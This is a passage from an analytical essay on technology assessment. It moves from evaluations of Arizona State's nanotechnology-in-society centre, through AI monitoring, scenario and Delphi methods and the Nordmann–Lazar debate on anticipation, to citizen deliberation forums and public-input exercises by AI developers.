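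Youtie and colleagues used the same survey and interviews to interpret their own study of publications. Participants reported that the centre's concepts, such as anticipatory governance, had influenced them more than its skills and methods had. Many used these concepts in research, and others in teaching, professional work or public communication. These reports indicate what kind of influence the centre had, but not how large it was, because people can rank concepts above methods when neither has affected them much.

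One concrete example from the interviews came from a laboratory where environmental scientists studying nanoparticles decided to frame a publication around its likely social relevance, and named consumer products that children were likely to eat. One of them tentatively credited the centre with the group's wider interest in social impact, saying "I don't know if it's CNS". Youtie and colleagues point out that counting citations would have missed the connection, because the publication cited none of the centre's work. The scientists did change how they chose and presented a topic, but the change was modest and its cause is uncertain.

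Citations show that natural scientists knew about the centre, since 35 per cent of citations to its articles came from papers in the physical and biological sciences. Its effect on other social scientists is easier to see. Its papers made up just over a tenth of the social science literature on nanotechnology but attracted 14 per cent of the citations, and its senior members were central to the field's network of co-authors. However, Youtie and colleagues describe that network as loose and say they cannot establish that the centre caused it to form.

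The survey could not have tested either version of the hypothesis. It took place once, eight years after the centre opened, so it did not measure what participants had thought or done beforehand. It covered only people who had come to the centre, many of whom probably came because they were already interested in social questions. The interviewees were those who had stayed longest. To estimate the effect on nanoscience, the assessors would have needed similar researchers who had no contact with the centre, and a record of what both groups decided to study. The published account of the survey describes neither.

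People who had helped build the centre also evaluated it. The five people who wrote the assessment by Radatz and colleagues included Guston, the centre's director; Elizabeth Corley, who co-led its second grant; and Erik Fisher, who led the laboratory project. Jan Youtie also co-led the second grant, which helped pay for her study. As insiders, the evaluators knew the work well and could reach the participants, and Youtie and colleagues are open about the limits of their methods. But the evaluators had a professional stake in the result, and the centre had trained, hosted or funded many of the people they questioned.

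### Judgements from outside the centre

Independent evidence is scarce and concerns somewhat different questions. SRI Education, an outside research group, did a case study of how university scientists and museum professionals worked together on the social and ethical side of nanotechnology. The study, which NISE Net, the museums' network, has published, did not examine laboratories.

The most useful outside criticism comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In *Specificity and Engagement*, Shumpert, Wolfe and colleagues (2014) asked whether nanoscientists could use scholarship on the ethical, legal and social issues in their field. They reviewed 91 publications from 2003 to 2010, starting with leading scholars, often with substantial funding from the National Science Foundation. Almost 64 per cent of the publications treated nanotechnology as a single category.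 Only 10 per cent discussed particular materials or technologies, and more than 81 per cent did not tie their concerns to any particular use.

Such differences matter greatly to a scientist. Single-walled carbon nanotubes, for example, are significantly more toxic than multi-walled ones. One nanoscientist at Oak Ridge said that medical staff readily accepted iron oxide nanomaterials for disinfecting equipment but rejected them where they might touch a patient's body. An article about the risks of "nanotechnology" does not help a chemist with either distinction. Shumpert and colleagues found it hard to see how scientists, managers or funders could use most of this literature to decide what to study or support. They say interviews with 17 scientists at Oak Ridge's nanoscience centre supported this conclusion.

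Their review covered a whole field, not just CNS-ASU, and publications were only part of the centre's work. A social scientist in a laboratory can discuss a particular nanotube without publishing on it. CNS-ASU listed one of the reviewers, David Bjornstad, among its many collaborators, but the reviewers worked elsewhere and were willing to criticise their own specialty.

Their finding also helps explain the survey results. Broad concepts spread easily because people in many occupations can understand and use them, but that breadth limits their use in the laboratory. An idea like anticipatory governance may lead an environmental scientist to study products that children eat, but it will not help a chemist choose between two nanotubes. To help with that choice, the assessor needs to know the material almost as well as the chemist does.

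Berube (2018), who with one of the centre's senior members had led a research project on public engagement, is harsher about how scientists and social scientists usually work together. He writes that scientists typically meet social scientists who have been added to large grants, "sometimes as window dressing" and sometimes as assessors, and that a social scientist on a federally funded team probably has no colleague from the same field. CNS-ASU avoided that isolation by bringing many social scientists together under their own budget, but the separate budget also meant that laboratories had no obligation to act on the centre's findings.

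### After the funding ended

More than 100 people from nearly 50 institutions marked the end of the grant at a conference on the centre's legacy. According to Ash's *Partner Highlight*, Jamey Wetmore and Ira Bennett, who had led the centre's education and outreach, became co-directors of a new centre for engagement and training in science and society, and Guston became founding director of a new school at the university. The School for the Future of Innovation in Society (2021) says that it was created in July 2015, a year before the grant ran out, and that it combined four existing graduate programmes. A companion institute grouped together several research centres. The university turned part of a temporary project into permanent teaching and research posts. The subject also widened, and the international society that the centre had helped to found replaced nanoscience in its name with new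 and emerging technologies.

The connection with nanotechnology laboratories seems to have lasted less well. In July 2024 the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, which coordinates federal nanotechnology research, held a workshop with ten social scientists. It deliberately invited few specialists in nanotechnology, to attract new scholars, and one goal was "reinvigorating networks" between the national programme and social science. Participants suggested that calls for research proposals, which traditionally target only natural and physical scientists, could require or reward the inclusion of social scientists. Guston and Sarewitz had asked for much the same integration 22 years earlier. By 2024, many of the scholars who learned these methods on nanotechnology had taken them to other fields, including biotechnology and, most recently, AI.

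## Monitoring and scenario methods, from nanotechnology to AI

Guston and Sarewitz wanted assessors to look ahead by monitoring a technology for early signs of its direction and writing scenarios about it. Researchers now apply both methods to AI. People who monitor AI see different things from people who monitor nanotechnology, and philosophers still disagree about what people can learn from scenarios.

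### What outsiders can see of AI

Nanotechnology assessors mostly monitored publicly funded science, where researchers want to publish. Outsiders can observe a great deal about frontier AI products but much less about the research behind them.

| What assessors want to know | Nanotechnology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers are working on | Publications, patents, laboratory visits | Whatever companies choose to publish; visits need a company's permission |
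| How people use the technology | No comparable records | Detailed records, which developers hold |
| What harm it does | Toxicology and environmental studies | News reports collected in incident databases |
| What the public thinks | Surveys of people who had mostly never heard of it | Surveys of people who often use it |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, launched an AI Incidents Monitor in November 2023. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Steering AI's Future*, explain that the monitor uses machine-learning models to find and classify reports of AI incidents and hazards in reputable news media worldwide. Analysts can follow harms as they occur and look for "weak signals", the first hints of a larger problem. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor relied entirely on the press, so its coverage was probably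 incomplete and unrepresentative. The OECD planned to add public submissions, court rulings and the decisions of oversight bodies.

Counts from such a database are hard to interpret because a rise could mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that more journalists are writing about it. The press also learns of most incidents after a product's release. When something goes wrong while a company is testing a model or using it internally, outsiders find out only if an insider tells them.

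Developers have better evidence of everyday use, and in 2025 two of them published some of it. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic used a program to sort conversations with the company's Claude models by occupational task, and found that software work was the most common. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted messages to OpenAI's chatbot in a similar way and found that most were unrelated to paid work. Nanotechnology assessors had no comparable data. But each company decides which conversations to sample, which categories to use and when to publish, and outsiders can't check the sorting against the conversations because they are private.

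Usage data and opinion surveys do not show what a company is training now, so outsiders rely on indirect evidence such as technical papers, the safety documents released with new models, and the construction of data centres, which are too large to hide. Voluntary promises of earlier access may not fill this gap. In a 2024 expert survey, one respondent said that developers had promised the United Kingdom early access to models for testing but had not provided it. Companies can also withdraw access that they grant voluntarily.

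Monitors can instead watch where people use AI. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, propose a global observatory for AI in nuclear energy. Engineers already use AI to design reactor cores, simulate how materials behave under radiation and plan maintenance, and staff and students use chatbots in ways that nobody has properly documented. Verma and Williams would require people to declare their use of AI in every aspect of nuclear work. They also want monitors to study how people governed similar technologies in the past and to follow current research for signs of future uses. They warn that companies promoting the technology could capture the monitoring system unless its staff are independent and understand both reactors and AI.

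The observatory is only a proposal, so nobody knows how well it would work. Its advantage is that nuclear regulators already supervise plant operators closely and could ask them for records without an AI company's help. However, it would detect a problem in the model only after it had reached a power station.

### Early warning signs from causal maps

Monitoring can produce more signals than anyone can follow. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone suggested choosing among them by looking for "canaries", early advances in AI that would bring a much more consequential development closer. The term refers to the birds that miners took underground to detect gas.

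The method starts with an outcome people want to anticipate, such as large-scale voter manipulation. Experts draw a causal map of the milestones that might lead to it, with an arrow from each milestone to any other it would help bring about. A milestone with many outgoing arrows makes a good canary, because progress there would help bring about several others. Monitors then watch for that milestone, and decision makers can prepare their response before it arrives. Cremer and Whittlestone want affected citizens as well as experts to help decide which outcomes matter.

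For an AI system that can run a scientific project without help, experts might list three milestones: noticing its own mistakes, working on one task for weeks, and operating laboratory equipment. If they believe that noticing mistakes would help with the other two, that milestone has the most outgoing arrows in their diagram, and monitors should test new models for it first.

Drawing the map forces experts to state what they think depends on what, so others can see where they disagree. But their beliefs about those dependencies may be wrong. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar recalls that in mid-2022 many people thought real competence in language would require artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Language models became fluent without it. Anyone who had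 drawn a map on that assumption would have mistaken fluent language for a sign that general intelligence had arrived.

Secrecy also limits the method, because a canary is useful as a warning only to people who can observe it. If a milestone first appears in a model that a company uses internally, outsiders may learn of it months later or not at all.

### How people build and use scenarios

Scenario writers usually begin with a question and a date. They list the forces that could affect the answer, pick out those that are both important and uncertain, and work out what would follow if each developed differently. They then write a short narrative for each combination worth considering. Perset and colleagues describe several sources of material, including expert surveys, trends in current data, and "horizon scanning", a broad search for developments that could upset expectations. Writers may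 also include a "wild card", an unlikely event with very large effects.

Lazar offers three simple scenarios for AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks without direct human supervision. In the first, agents impress in demonstrations but stall for years because they remain unreliable in practice. In the second, they learn to do almost anything a competent person can do with a computer. In the third, they surpass people in every respect. He considers all three possible and is more interested in how each would affect society than in which is most likely.

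A government could use these scenarios to test a rule that a person must approve every purchase an agent makes. If agents stop improving, the rule adds little work. If they become as capable as office workers, people may have to approve hundreds of purchases a day and will probably stop reading them. If agents surpass people, the person approving a purchase may not understand the reasons for it. The government would learn that its rule works only while agents are weak, without having to know which future will happen.

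Scenarios can also narrow people's thinking. Aykut et al. warn in a *Science & Technology Studies* editorial that expert knowledge about the future reduces its openness and may close off possibilities for political action. A government that studied only Lazar's three scenarios might never ask whether it wants agents to make purchases at all.

### A policy Delphi on European AI rules

A Delphi study surveys experts anonymously in several rounds. Organisers normally report the results of each round to the experts, who then reconsider their answers. The aim is usually a consensus or a forecast. In a policy Delphi, organisers instead look for the full range of opinion on a question with no single correct answer. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a policy Delphi on the future of AI governance in Europe.

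They tested their topics at an expert meeting in Brussels in October 2023, and in April 2024 invited 203 specialists from universities, think tanks, industry and European Union institutions. The first round had 18 items and 22 respondents. For eight items, respondents rated a statement about the future from one to five, first for how probable it was and then for how desirable. They could explain each answer in writing. The second round had 12 items, mostly on specific policies, and 19 respondents, 12 of whom had also answered the first. In total, 29 people responded, about one in seven of those invited. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and one answered the second.

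The panel rated probability and desirability separately, and the main finding was that it often wanted what it did not expect. Strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade were considered desirable by 86 per cent, but likely by only about a quarter. Conversely, 81 per cent thought AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, which nobody wanted. Respondents also considered new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance highly desirable but much less probable, and they put citizen participation last when they had to rank their priorities.

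In the second round, respondents rated what would keep the European Union's AI Act useful as the technology changes. Two-thirds gave the highest rating to adequate resources for the authorities that enforce it. Respondents gave lower scores to features that lawmakers often rely on for this purpose, such as a definition of AI that does not depend on any particular technology. Seventy-nine per cent considered model development and training an important stage for the European Union to regulate, and 73 per cent said the same of deployment and use.

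The panel's membership probably affected these answers. Eighty per cent disagreed with continuing to rely on industry self-regulation, but hardly anyone on the panel worked in industry. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it matters less for the finding on enforcement, because companies also want legal certainty.

Ojanen and colleagues used a generous measure of consensus. They usually added together the two neighbouring answers that respondents chose most, and called the result a high consensus if it reached about 80 per cent. They counted the question of whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons as high consensus because 41 per cent of the panel answered "unlikely" and another 41 per cent chose the neutral middle.

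They also departed from the usual procedure by giving the panel only general findings from the first round, because the written answers were long, and by admitting new people to the second, because they wanted more points of view. Experts in a Delphi study are supposed to reconsider their opinions after reading other people's arguments. These experts had little opportunity to do so, which made the exercise closer to two linked surveys.

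Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the policy Delphi is well suited to a fast-moving subject like AI. The separate ratings do show where experts have given up on something they want, which an ordinary forecast would miss. The evidence that the panel could predict events is weaker. Ojanen and colleagues note that, as respondents expected, governments have not restricted large models for safety reasons, but correctly guessing that nothing will change is a weak test of foresight. The study appeared in December 2025, about a year and a half after the experts answered. By then the European Commission had proposed loosening its digital laws, including the AI Act. Organisers who wanted to influence a particular model would have to report within weeks.

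### Nordmann's objection

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to much of this kind of thinking when it was mainly about nanotechnology. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticises ethicists who debate the consequences of technologies that may never exist. People can accept some of his premises without accepting the others.

Nordmann begins by criticising writers who raise a possibility and, by the end of the sentence, treat it as a certainty. For example, a writer may say that machines could one day read thoughts, and that this seems to call for new laws on mental privacy. Nordmann finds the same pattern in claims that society must rewrite its criminal codes to hold intelligent machines responsible, and in discussions of the medical chips that van Merkerk studied. In the most extreme case, advocates of research on ageing argue that if science could extend life indefinitely, anyone who questions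 the research is complicit in murder.

Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource, so ethicists who spend time on incredible futures have less time for what is already happening. He later gave the example of fracking, an old method of extracting gas. In his account, it surprised energy analysts because they were concentrating on what the latest science might bring.

Nordmann's most basic premise is that nobody has the knowledge these debates require. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he develops it by separating two meanings of "the future". The first is a later moment in the world people already know. A learner driver prepares for a child to run into the road after a ball because children have done so before, and scientists can project rising sea levels from present trends. The second is a different world created by new technology. Mind-reading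 machines belong to such a world because they depend on breakthroughs that have not happened.

By the time such machines existed, people would have grown up with the technology and would judge it by values it had helped to form. Nordmann therefore thinks that judging their world by present values is paternalistic and that claiming to anticipate it is incoherent. He wants assessors to examine what exists now, including research programmes, funding decisions and scientists' promises, and to prepare for surprises by building institutions that learn quickly.

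### Anticipation without prediction

Guston's reply depends on distinguishing anticipation from prediction. A prediction fails if something else happens. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* describes anticipation as a capacity that can "act on a variety of inputs", which need not include an accurate forecast. Guston and Sarewitz had made the same point about hurricanes in 2002.

Nordmann agrees that people can prepare without a forecast, as firefighters do. But he doubts that scenarios of unprecedented technologies train people in the same way, because firefighters practise for events that resemble earlier ones. Guston, whom Nordmann quotes, fears that an "ethical ostrich that hides from the future" may help present injustices to continue. Nordmann answers that people can imagine other worlds as freely as they like, provided they treat these worlds as proposals to accept or reject.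 He thinks that once a writer calls a world a possible future, readers prepare for it instead of asking whether they want it.

Nordmann says his criticism is compatible with several forms of real-time technology assessment. He would object to a workshop that discussed a description of AI agents under the title "Office work in 2035", but not to one that discussed the same description under the title "One way to organise office work". Nobody seems to have tested whether the title changes what participants say, though it would be an easy experiment.

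Diane Michelfelder makes a more direct case for speculation about computing in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines* (2011). She argues that speculation can reveal neglected values, help people see an issue differently and let them raise questions that would otherwise go unasked.

### Lazar's technological horizon

Lazar concedes that much writing about the future of AI has been poor. He cites early warnings that AI-generated content would by itself destroy democratic institutions, and theories of human extinction that ignore the society in which the AI would operate. He proposes looking only as far as a "technological horizon", which takes in the futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know about present AI and institutions. He argues that assessors should ask which hazards and opportunities would arise if today's systems gained abilities that are realistically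 within reach, and should not try to predict how everything will turn out.

He applies this to AI agents. He expects them to concentrate power further unless something counteracts the tendency, because a few large companies dominate the digital economy and agents will extend the power of whoever controls them. This is one pressure among many, and assessors can respond to it by designing agents that are under their users' control rather than a platform's.

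Lazar thinks anticipation is most valuable when four conditions hold: progress is rapid, discoveries reach society quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people can still influence them. He admits the second is contentious, because new technologies often take years to spread. But he points out that companies can deliver a new AI model to billions of people through a software update.

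On the last condition, he contrasts AI with nanotechnology, where he thinks ethicists had little power to affect results. In AI, he argues, designers can alter a system's behaviour directly. Designers do have that power, but it gives outsiders no influence over them. The nanotechnology programmes at least had laboratories that admitted social scientists.

Lazar's main evidence that anticipation works is the research on discrimination by machine-learning systems. Researchers warned early that such systems would reproduce bias, and proposed ways to reduce it. Lazar thinks the harm has so far been less severe than these warnings gave reason to fear, and he credits the warnings. He could be right, but he gives no measurements, and his claim has the same weakness as Guston and Sarewitz's test of whether scenario S′ had replaced S. The harm may have been less than feared because companies adopted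 the systems slowly, or because the early fears were exaggerated.

### How well the objection survives

Nordmann's criticism of the slide from "if" to "then" still holds, and Lazar in effect accepts it. Lazar keeps his projections conditional, and when he argues that an advanced form of AI deserves attention now, he gives reasons for thinking it could arrive, as Nordmann asks.

The claim that nobody has the necessary knowledge applies only to distant futures. Companies already sell AI agents, so predicting a more reliable agent next year is more like predicting sea-level rise than predicting a mind-reading machine. The argument about changing values is also weak over short periods, because next year's models will have mostly the same users as today's.

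The hard case is what Lazar calls transformative AI, which would rapidly and radically change almost every part of society. He thinks it may lie within the horizon, because the companies now at the frontier will probably build it from systems like the present ones, in a world whose institutions are broadly familiar. Even if he is right, those institutions would not stay familiar for long, since by his own definition the technology would soon change them. Assessors could therefore say something useful about its arrival, but much less about the years that followed. Lazar accepts that thinking about a whole society after such a change carries a much greater risk of error.

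He suggests a more cautious approach for this case, in which assessors examine whether a company's own vision of the future is acceptable. If a company says it is building a safe superintelligence, for example, they can ask how citizens would keep democratic control over it. Nordmann recommends almost the same exercise, and for him its advantage is that nobody has to decide whether the vision will come true.

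Lazar replies to the argument about scarce attention that concern for one problem may reduce or increase concern for another, and that only evidence can show which. Neither philosopher supplies any, but the policy Delphi offers a little. When its 22 respondents chose up to three prominent risks for democratic societies, 12 picked the concentration of power in AI companies and five picked the safety and security of advanced systems. Thinking about the future had not distracted these experts from existing problems, though most of them studied or worked on current policy and the question was about democracy.

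The premise that attention to speculative futures takes attention away from present issues holds better within a single project than for public concern, which may be able to grow. An afternoon workshop has a fixed length, so spending half an hour on superintelligence leaves less time for the model the company is about to release.

### Anticipatory governance as government policy

In April 2024, ministers of OECD countries welcomed the *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (OECD, 2024). The framework has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. "Strategic intelligence" covers monitoring, foresight and technology assessment. "Agile regulation" means rules that governments test and revise as a technology develops, together with voluntary standards and codes of conduct.

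Two of Guston's three parts, foresight and engagement, have clear counterparts in the OECD framework. Integration, the work inside laboratories, has no element of its own. The OECD comes closest to it when it encourages interdisciplinary research and engineering and asks innovators to consider values in the design of a technology. The OECD says that anticipatory governance needs a "whole-of-government approach", and it designed the framework with and for science ministries, regulators, foresight units and agencies for health, the environment and the economy. Guston described a capacity extended through society, whereas most of the OECD's actions are for governments, although it also mentions society and innovators.

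Perset and colleagues apply the five elements to AI, mainly through the OECD's own activities. Since July 2023, for instance, an expert group on AI futures has reviewed research, held discussions and consulted the public. It identified 21 possible benefits, 38 possible risks and 66 possible policy responses, then chose priorities for governments. The lists are useful for drafting policy but too general to help an engineer decide what to include in a model's training data. Shumpert and colleagues criticized writing on the ethics of nanotechnology for the same reason.

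Regulatory sandboxes bring governments closer to developers. In a sandbox, a regulator lets a company test a product for a limited period, typically about six months, and suspends some of the usual rules. Norway's data protection authority opened one for AI in 2020. Sandboxes resemble the early controlled experiments of constructive technology assessment, but a company usually enters with a product in mind, after many of the basic choices about the underlying model. In the policy Delphi, only half of the respondents rated sandboxes important for keeping the AI Act up to date, and sandboxes ranked last among the six options.

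For decisions inside a company, Perset and colleagues rely on due diligence, in which a business identifies the harm its products might do and takes steps to prevent it. They recommend that companies set limits on what they will build and consult the people a system would affect. They note that companies can best deal with risks in the earliest stages of innovation, though at that stage a company would be assessing itself.

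## Public deliberation while a technology is being developed

A company that consults the people its system would affect still decides whom to ask, what to tell them and what to do with their answers. Participatory technology assessment is a group of methods for making those choices more openly. Organisers ask members of the public to study a technology and reach an informed judgement about it, preferably before it goes on sale. The best-known method is the consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology developed in the 1980s to involve lay people in decisions about new technologies.

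### How a participatory assessment runs

Organisers advertise for volunteers and ask applicants about their age, income, education and politics. They turn away people with a stake in the outcome and choose a panel that roughly resembles the wider population. They often pay panel members for their time, and give each one a background document that outside reviewers have checked for accuracy and balance.

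The panel then meets with a facilitator, discusses the document and decides what else it needs to know. Experts answer its questions. The members deliberate again, seeking recommendations they can all accept, and write a report. In Denmark, the board takes the report to parliament and distributes it to the press and public, so the panel knows from the start who will receive its work.

Sclove (2010), in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, argues that people are entitled to a say in technological decisions, and that lay panels are good at explaining the values at stake. He says the panels typically take two to 12 months, whereas the US Office of Technology Assessment usually needed two years for a report. He expects them to save money by helping governments and companies avoid public controversy. However, a sponsor could use the results merely to improve its publicity, as with Guston and Sarewitz's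 opinion surveys.

### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

In March 2008, CNS-ASU and researchers at North Carolina State University ran the largest American trial of the method on nanotechnology, with panels in Durham (New Hampshire), Atlanta, Madison, Golden (Colorado), Tempe and Berkeley. The subject was human enhancement, the use of nanotechnology and related fields to give people abilities beyond the ordinary. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) reproduces some of the descriptions of fictional products that panel members read. One product was a brain chip that would supply information during sleep, after the user had taken nine months of classes in how to think with it.

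More than 350 people applied. The organisers chose 89, and 74 finished. The members met face to face with their local panel over two weekends, in four sessions of six to seven hours. Between the weekends, all six panels met online for nine two-hour sessions, some of them with five outside experts. Participation required more than 40 hours in total, and each person received $500 on finishing.

The panels matched the country fairly well by sex and race, but less well by education and politics. Thirty-one per cent of members had been to graduate school, compared with 9 per cent of Americans, and 9 per cent were Republicans, compared with 27 per cent of Americans. The organisers tried unsuccessfully to recruit more people who were not Democrats.

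Each of the six panels wrote its own report, and the organisers did not seek a national consensus. Hamlett and colleagues counted how many panels raised each subject.

| Recommendation or concern | Panels |
|---|---|
| Effective regulation, through a new agency or a stronger Food and Drug Administration | 6 |
| Public information, including more deliberative panels and teaching in schools | 6 |
| Fair access to enhancements | 5 |
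| Funding for treatment of disease before enhancement | 5 |
| Careful monitoring and international safety standards | 5 |
| Public and private investment to maximise the benefits | 5 |
| A formal role for ethicists in decisions | 4 |
| Protection of privacy | 4 |
| The role of health insurance | 4 |
| Military or terrorist use | 3 |
| Environmental damage | 3 |
| The right to refuse enhancement | 3 |

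A regulator could use some of these recommendations, but most are too general to guide a scientist's work in the laboratory.

### What the panel members learned

The organisers surveyed members before and after the forum. Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, reports that the average score on six factual questions rose from 4.0 to 5.3. He also calculated a score from −6 to 12 that rewarded confidence in right answers and penalised confidence in wrong ones. It rose from 3.7 to 9.0, so members had become much surer of what they knew.

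Before the forum, 55 per cent of participants had no view on whether the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks, but afterwards this fell to 3 per cent. The share expecting more benefit than risk rose from 23 to 46 per cent, and the share expecting the reverse rose from 6 to 28 per cent. Nearly everyone was hopeful before and after, but the share who were worried rose from 65 to 80 per cent.

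Opinions of some products changed more sharply, and the members distinguished clearly between treating illness and improving healthy people. Opposition to implants that transmit information from one brain to another rose from 30 to 51 per cent, while support for implants that detect disease early stayed at 89 per cent.

The reported fall in support for insurance coverage of enhancements depends heavily on how the organisers presented the results. Hamlett and colleagues report that the share who wanted insurers to pay for most enhancements fell from 74 to 55 per cent, while Cobb reports a fall from 40 to 38 per cent. The higher figures appear to exclude people who were unsure, who made up 46 per cent of the panel at first and 30 per cent at the end. Among all members, support for insurance hardly changed, but the share who thought individuals should pay rose from 14 to 32 per cent.

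Cobb also tested a common criticism of group discussion, that members drift towards the majority's initial view. He found little sign of this on the three issues he reports in detail. He cautions that few members had strong opinions about enhancement at the start, and that a panel on stem cells might behave differently.

He could not show that learning changed members' opinions, because their knowledge scores did not explain how their views changed. The forum also had no comparison group, so he could not separate the effect of deliberation from that of reading the background document. He doubts that anyone yet knows whether a cheaper exercise would work as well.

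### Criticism of the forum's design

Philbrick and Barandiaran, who both helped to run the Berkeley panel, call the exercise a proof of concept in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum* (2009), because it worked across three time zones and suited American political customs. The most detailed criticism, *Beyond Engagement Exercises* (Powell, Delborne and Colin, 2011), also comes from people close to the event. It draws on observation of the Madison panel, which Delborne facilitated, and on interviews with the panel's 14 members.

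The interviewees liked the weekend meetings, but most found the online sessions chaotic. Only a fraction of the members could type at any one time, and the rest watched. Three of the 13 members whose recordings survive said someone had dominated these sessions. Eight said nobody had, but one of them explained that there was no conversation to dominate. Across all the panels, the share of members who preferred meeting face to face rose from 33 per cent before the forum to 70 per cent afterwards.

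A more serious problem was that moderators controlled the agenda. In two of the online sessions, members made more than 40 comments about safety, health and the environment. They asked how factory workers might be exposed to tiny particles and where the waste would go. Moderators repeatedly ruled such questions off topic, saying that the forum was about enhancement and that most enhancement technologies did not yet exist. A Native American member from Tempe asked how tribes that rely on medicinal plants could make themselves heard if pollution spoiled their land. She tried several times to explain, then wrote that she gave up.

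This episode supports Nordmann's complaint that speculation about remote technologies takes attention from present ones. Members wanted to discuss the hundreds of nanotechnology products already in shops, and the organisers steered them back to brain chips. Half the panels still included environmental damage in their reports, so the moderators did not fully control the result. But the other panels might have included it too if the experts had received the questions.

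The dispute also affects how to interpret the members' agreement. In the survey, 90 per cent said their panel's report reflected their own preferences, and Hamlett and colleagues took this and similar answers as strong evidence that social pressure had not distorted the outcome. But several people in Madison told interviewers that they had kept opinions to themselves to avoid conflict or save time. Members can sincerely endorse a report even if it omits opinions they never raised.

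Powell and colleagues' evidence is limited because they interviewed people at only one site, where members were unusually well educated. The interviewers had also run the meetings, so members may have been reluctant to criticise their own facilitators and readier to blame the distant moderators.

### Where the recommendations went

No recipient of the forum's reports had a duty to respond. NC State University's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns* describes the aim as getting the public's concerns into policies while governments are still developing them. But the organisers promised members only that they would circulate the reports as widely as possible. In March 2009 several of the scholars involved briefed the Congressional Nanotechnology Caucus. The Center for Nanotechnology in Society's *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2008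 to September 30, 2009* records a briefing held with the caucus on nanotechnology and the public, for more than 60 people. The annual report also lists "more informed citizens" among the forum's benefits.

None of these accounts traces a law, a grant or an experiment to the panels' recommendations. The members seem to have expected this. Of the 13 Madison members whose interviews survive, only one clearly thought the report would have an impact, five thought it would not, and the rest were hopeful or undecided. Some believed they were subjects of an experiment on deliberation, which was partly true.

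In the national survey, members reported feeling more competent to take part in politics after the forum, but slightly less confident that officials would listen to people like them. Cobb thinks their confidence probably fell because the forum had no link to policy, and he advises future organisers to secure one.

In 2010, Sclove proposed a permanent organisation for this work. The resulting network, Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST), brought together Arizona State University, the Museum of Science in Boston and other institutions. It has worked on subjects including engineered algae and driverless vehicles, and in 2014 it held public forums to inform NASA's plans for asteroids.

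ECAST has sometimes brought decision makers into its public forums. Issues in Science and Technology's *Need Public Policy for Human Gene Editing, Heatwaves, or Asteroids* describes a 2017 forum in Phoenix on extreme weather, where local and state officials moved among the tables while more than 70 residents deliberated. Officials at such forums hear the discussion directly but remain free to ignore it. In December 2020 ECAST publicised a proposal for a participatory assessment unit inside the federal government. In October 2026 it announced on its *Policy & Outcomes* page that more than 225 people would deliberate on the future of American science in Boston, Charleston and Phoenix.

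### Public input to AI developers

AI companies can give the public a direct route to the people who make the technology, which the 2008 forum lacked. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. A constitution here is a set of written principles that a developer uses in training to make the model's answers more likely to follow them.

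The organisers wrote the opening question and some initial statements. Participants voted on these online and added their own, producing more than 1,100 statements and 38,000 votes. Researchers turned the most widely supported statements into principles. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility.

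Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution and compared the models. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the public's model showed less social bias in tests than the other model and did about as well in mathematics, language and helpfulness. A survey of participants could not have shown that public input can change a model's behaviour, as this test did, but the test does not show that participants would have preferred the model they helped to shape.

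The experiment had one documented effect on a product. In March 2024 Anthropic said it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The company chose which principle to adopt, and the earlier comparison cannot show how much that single addition mattered. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff. The company said it had sought comments on the document from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Expert comments can improve such a document but do not replace a public vote on its contents.

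In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for outside teams to design and test processes for democratic input on how AI should behave. It said the results would not bind its decisions for the time being. The teams tried methods such as video deliberation and AI-assisted searches for common ground. In January 2024 OpenAI announced a team to build on their work.

A more direct exercise followed in August 2025, when *Collective alignment* reported that OpenAI had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers to contentious requests. OpenAI compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. It reported adopting some and declining others, so outsiders could see some of what it had rejected. However,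 the participants' agreement with the Model Spec is not evidence that revising it changed a model's behaviour.

Meta's community forums are the closest of these exercises to the 2008 forum. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs them as deliberative polls, in which a broad sample of people answer a survey, read briefing material, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. In October 2023, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. In 2025, Meta joined other companies in a Stanford forum on AI agents. These polls measure changes in participants' opinions but not changes in Meta's products.

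| Exercise | Who chose the question | What the developer did | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Trained an experimental model; later adopted one principle | Differences between two trained models |
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | OpenAI set the theme; grant teams designed the experiments | Formed a team to continue the work | How well the trial methods worked |
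| OpenAI survey, 2025 | OpenAI | Revised parts of its Model Spec and declined other changes | Agreement with the existing document |
| Meta forums, 2023 and 2025 | Meta and Stanford, later with other companies | Treated the results as advice | Participants' opinions before and after |

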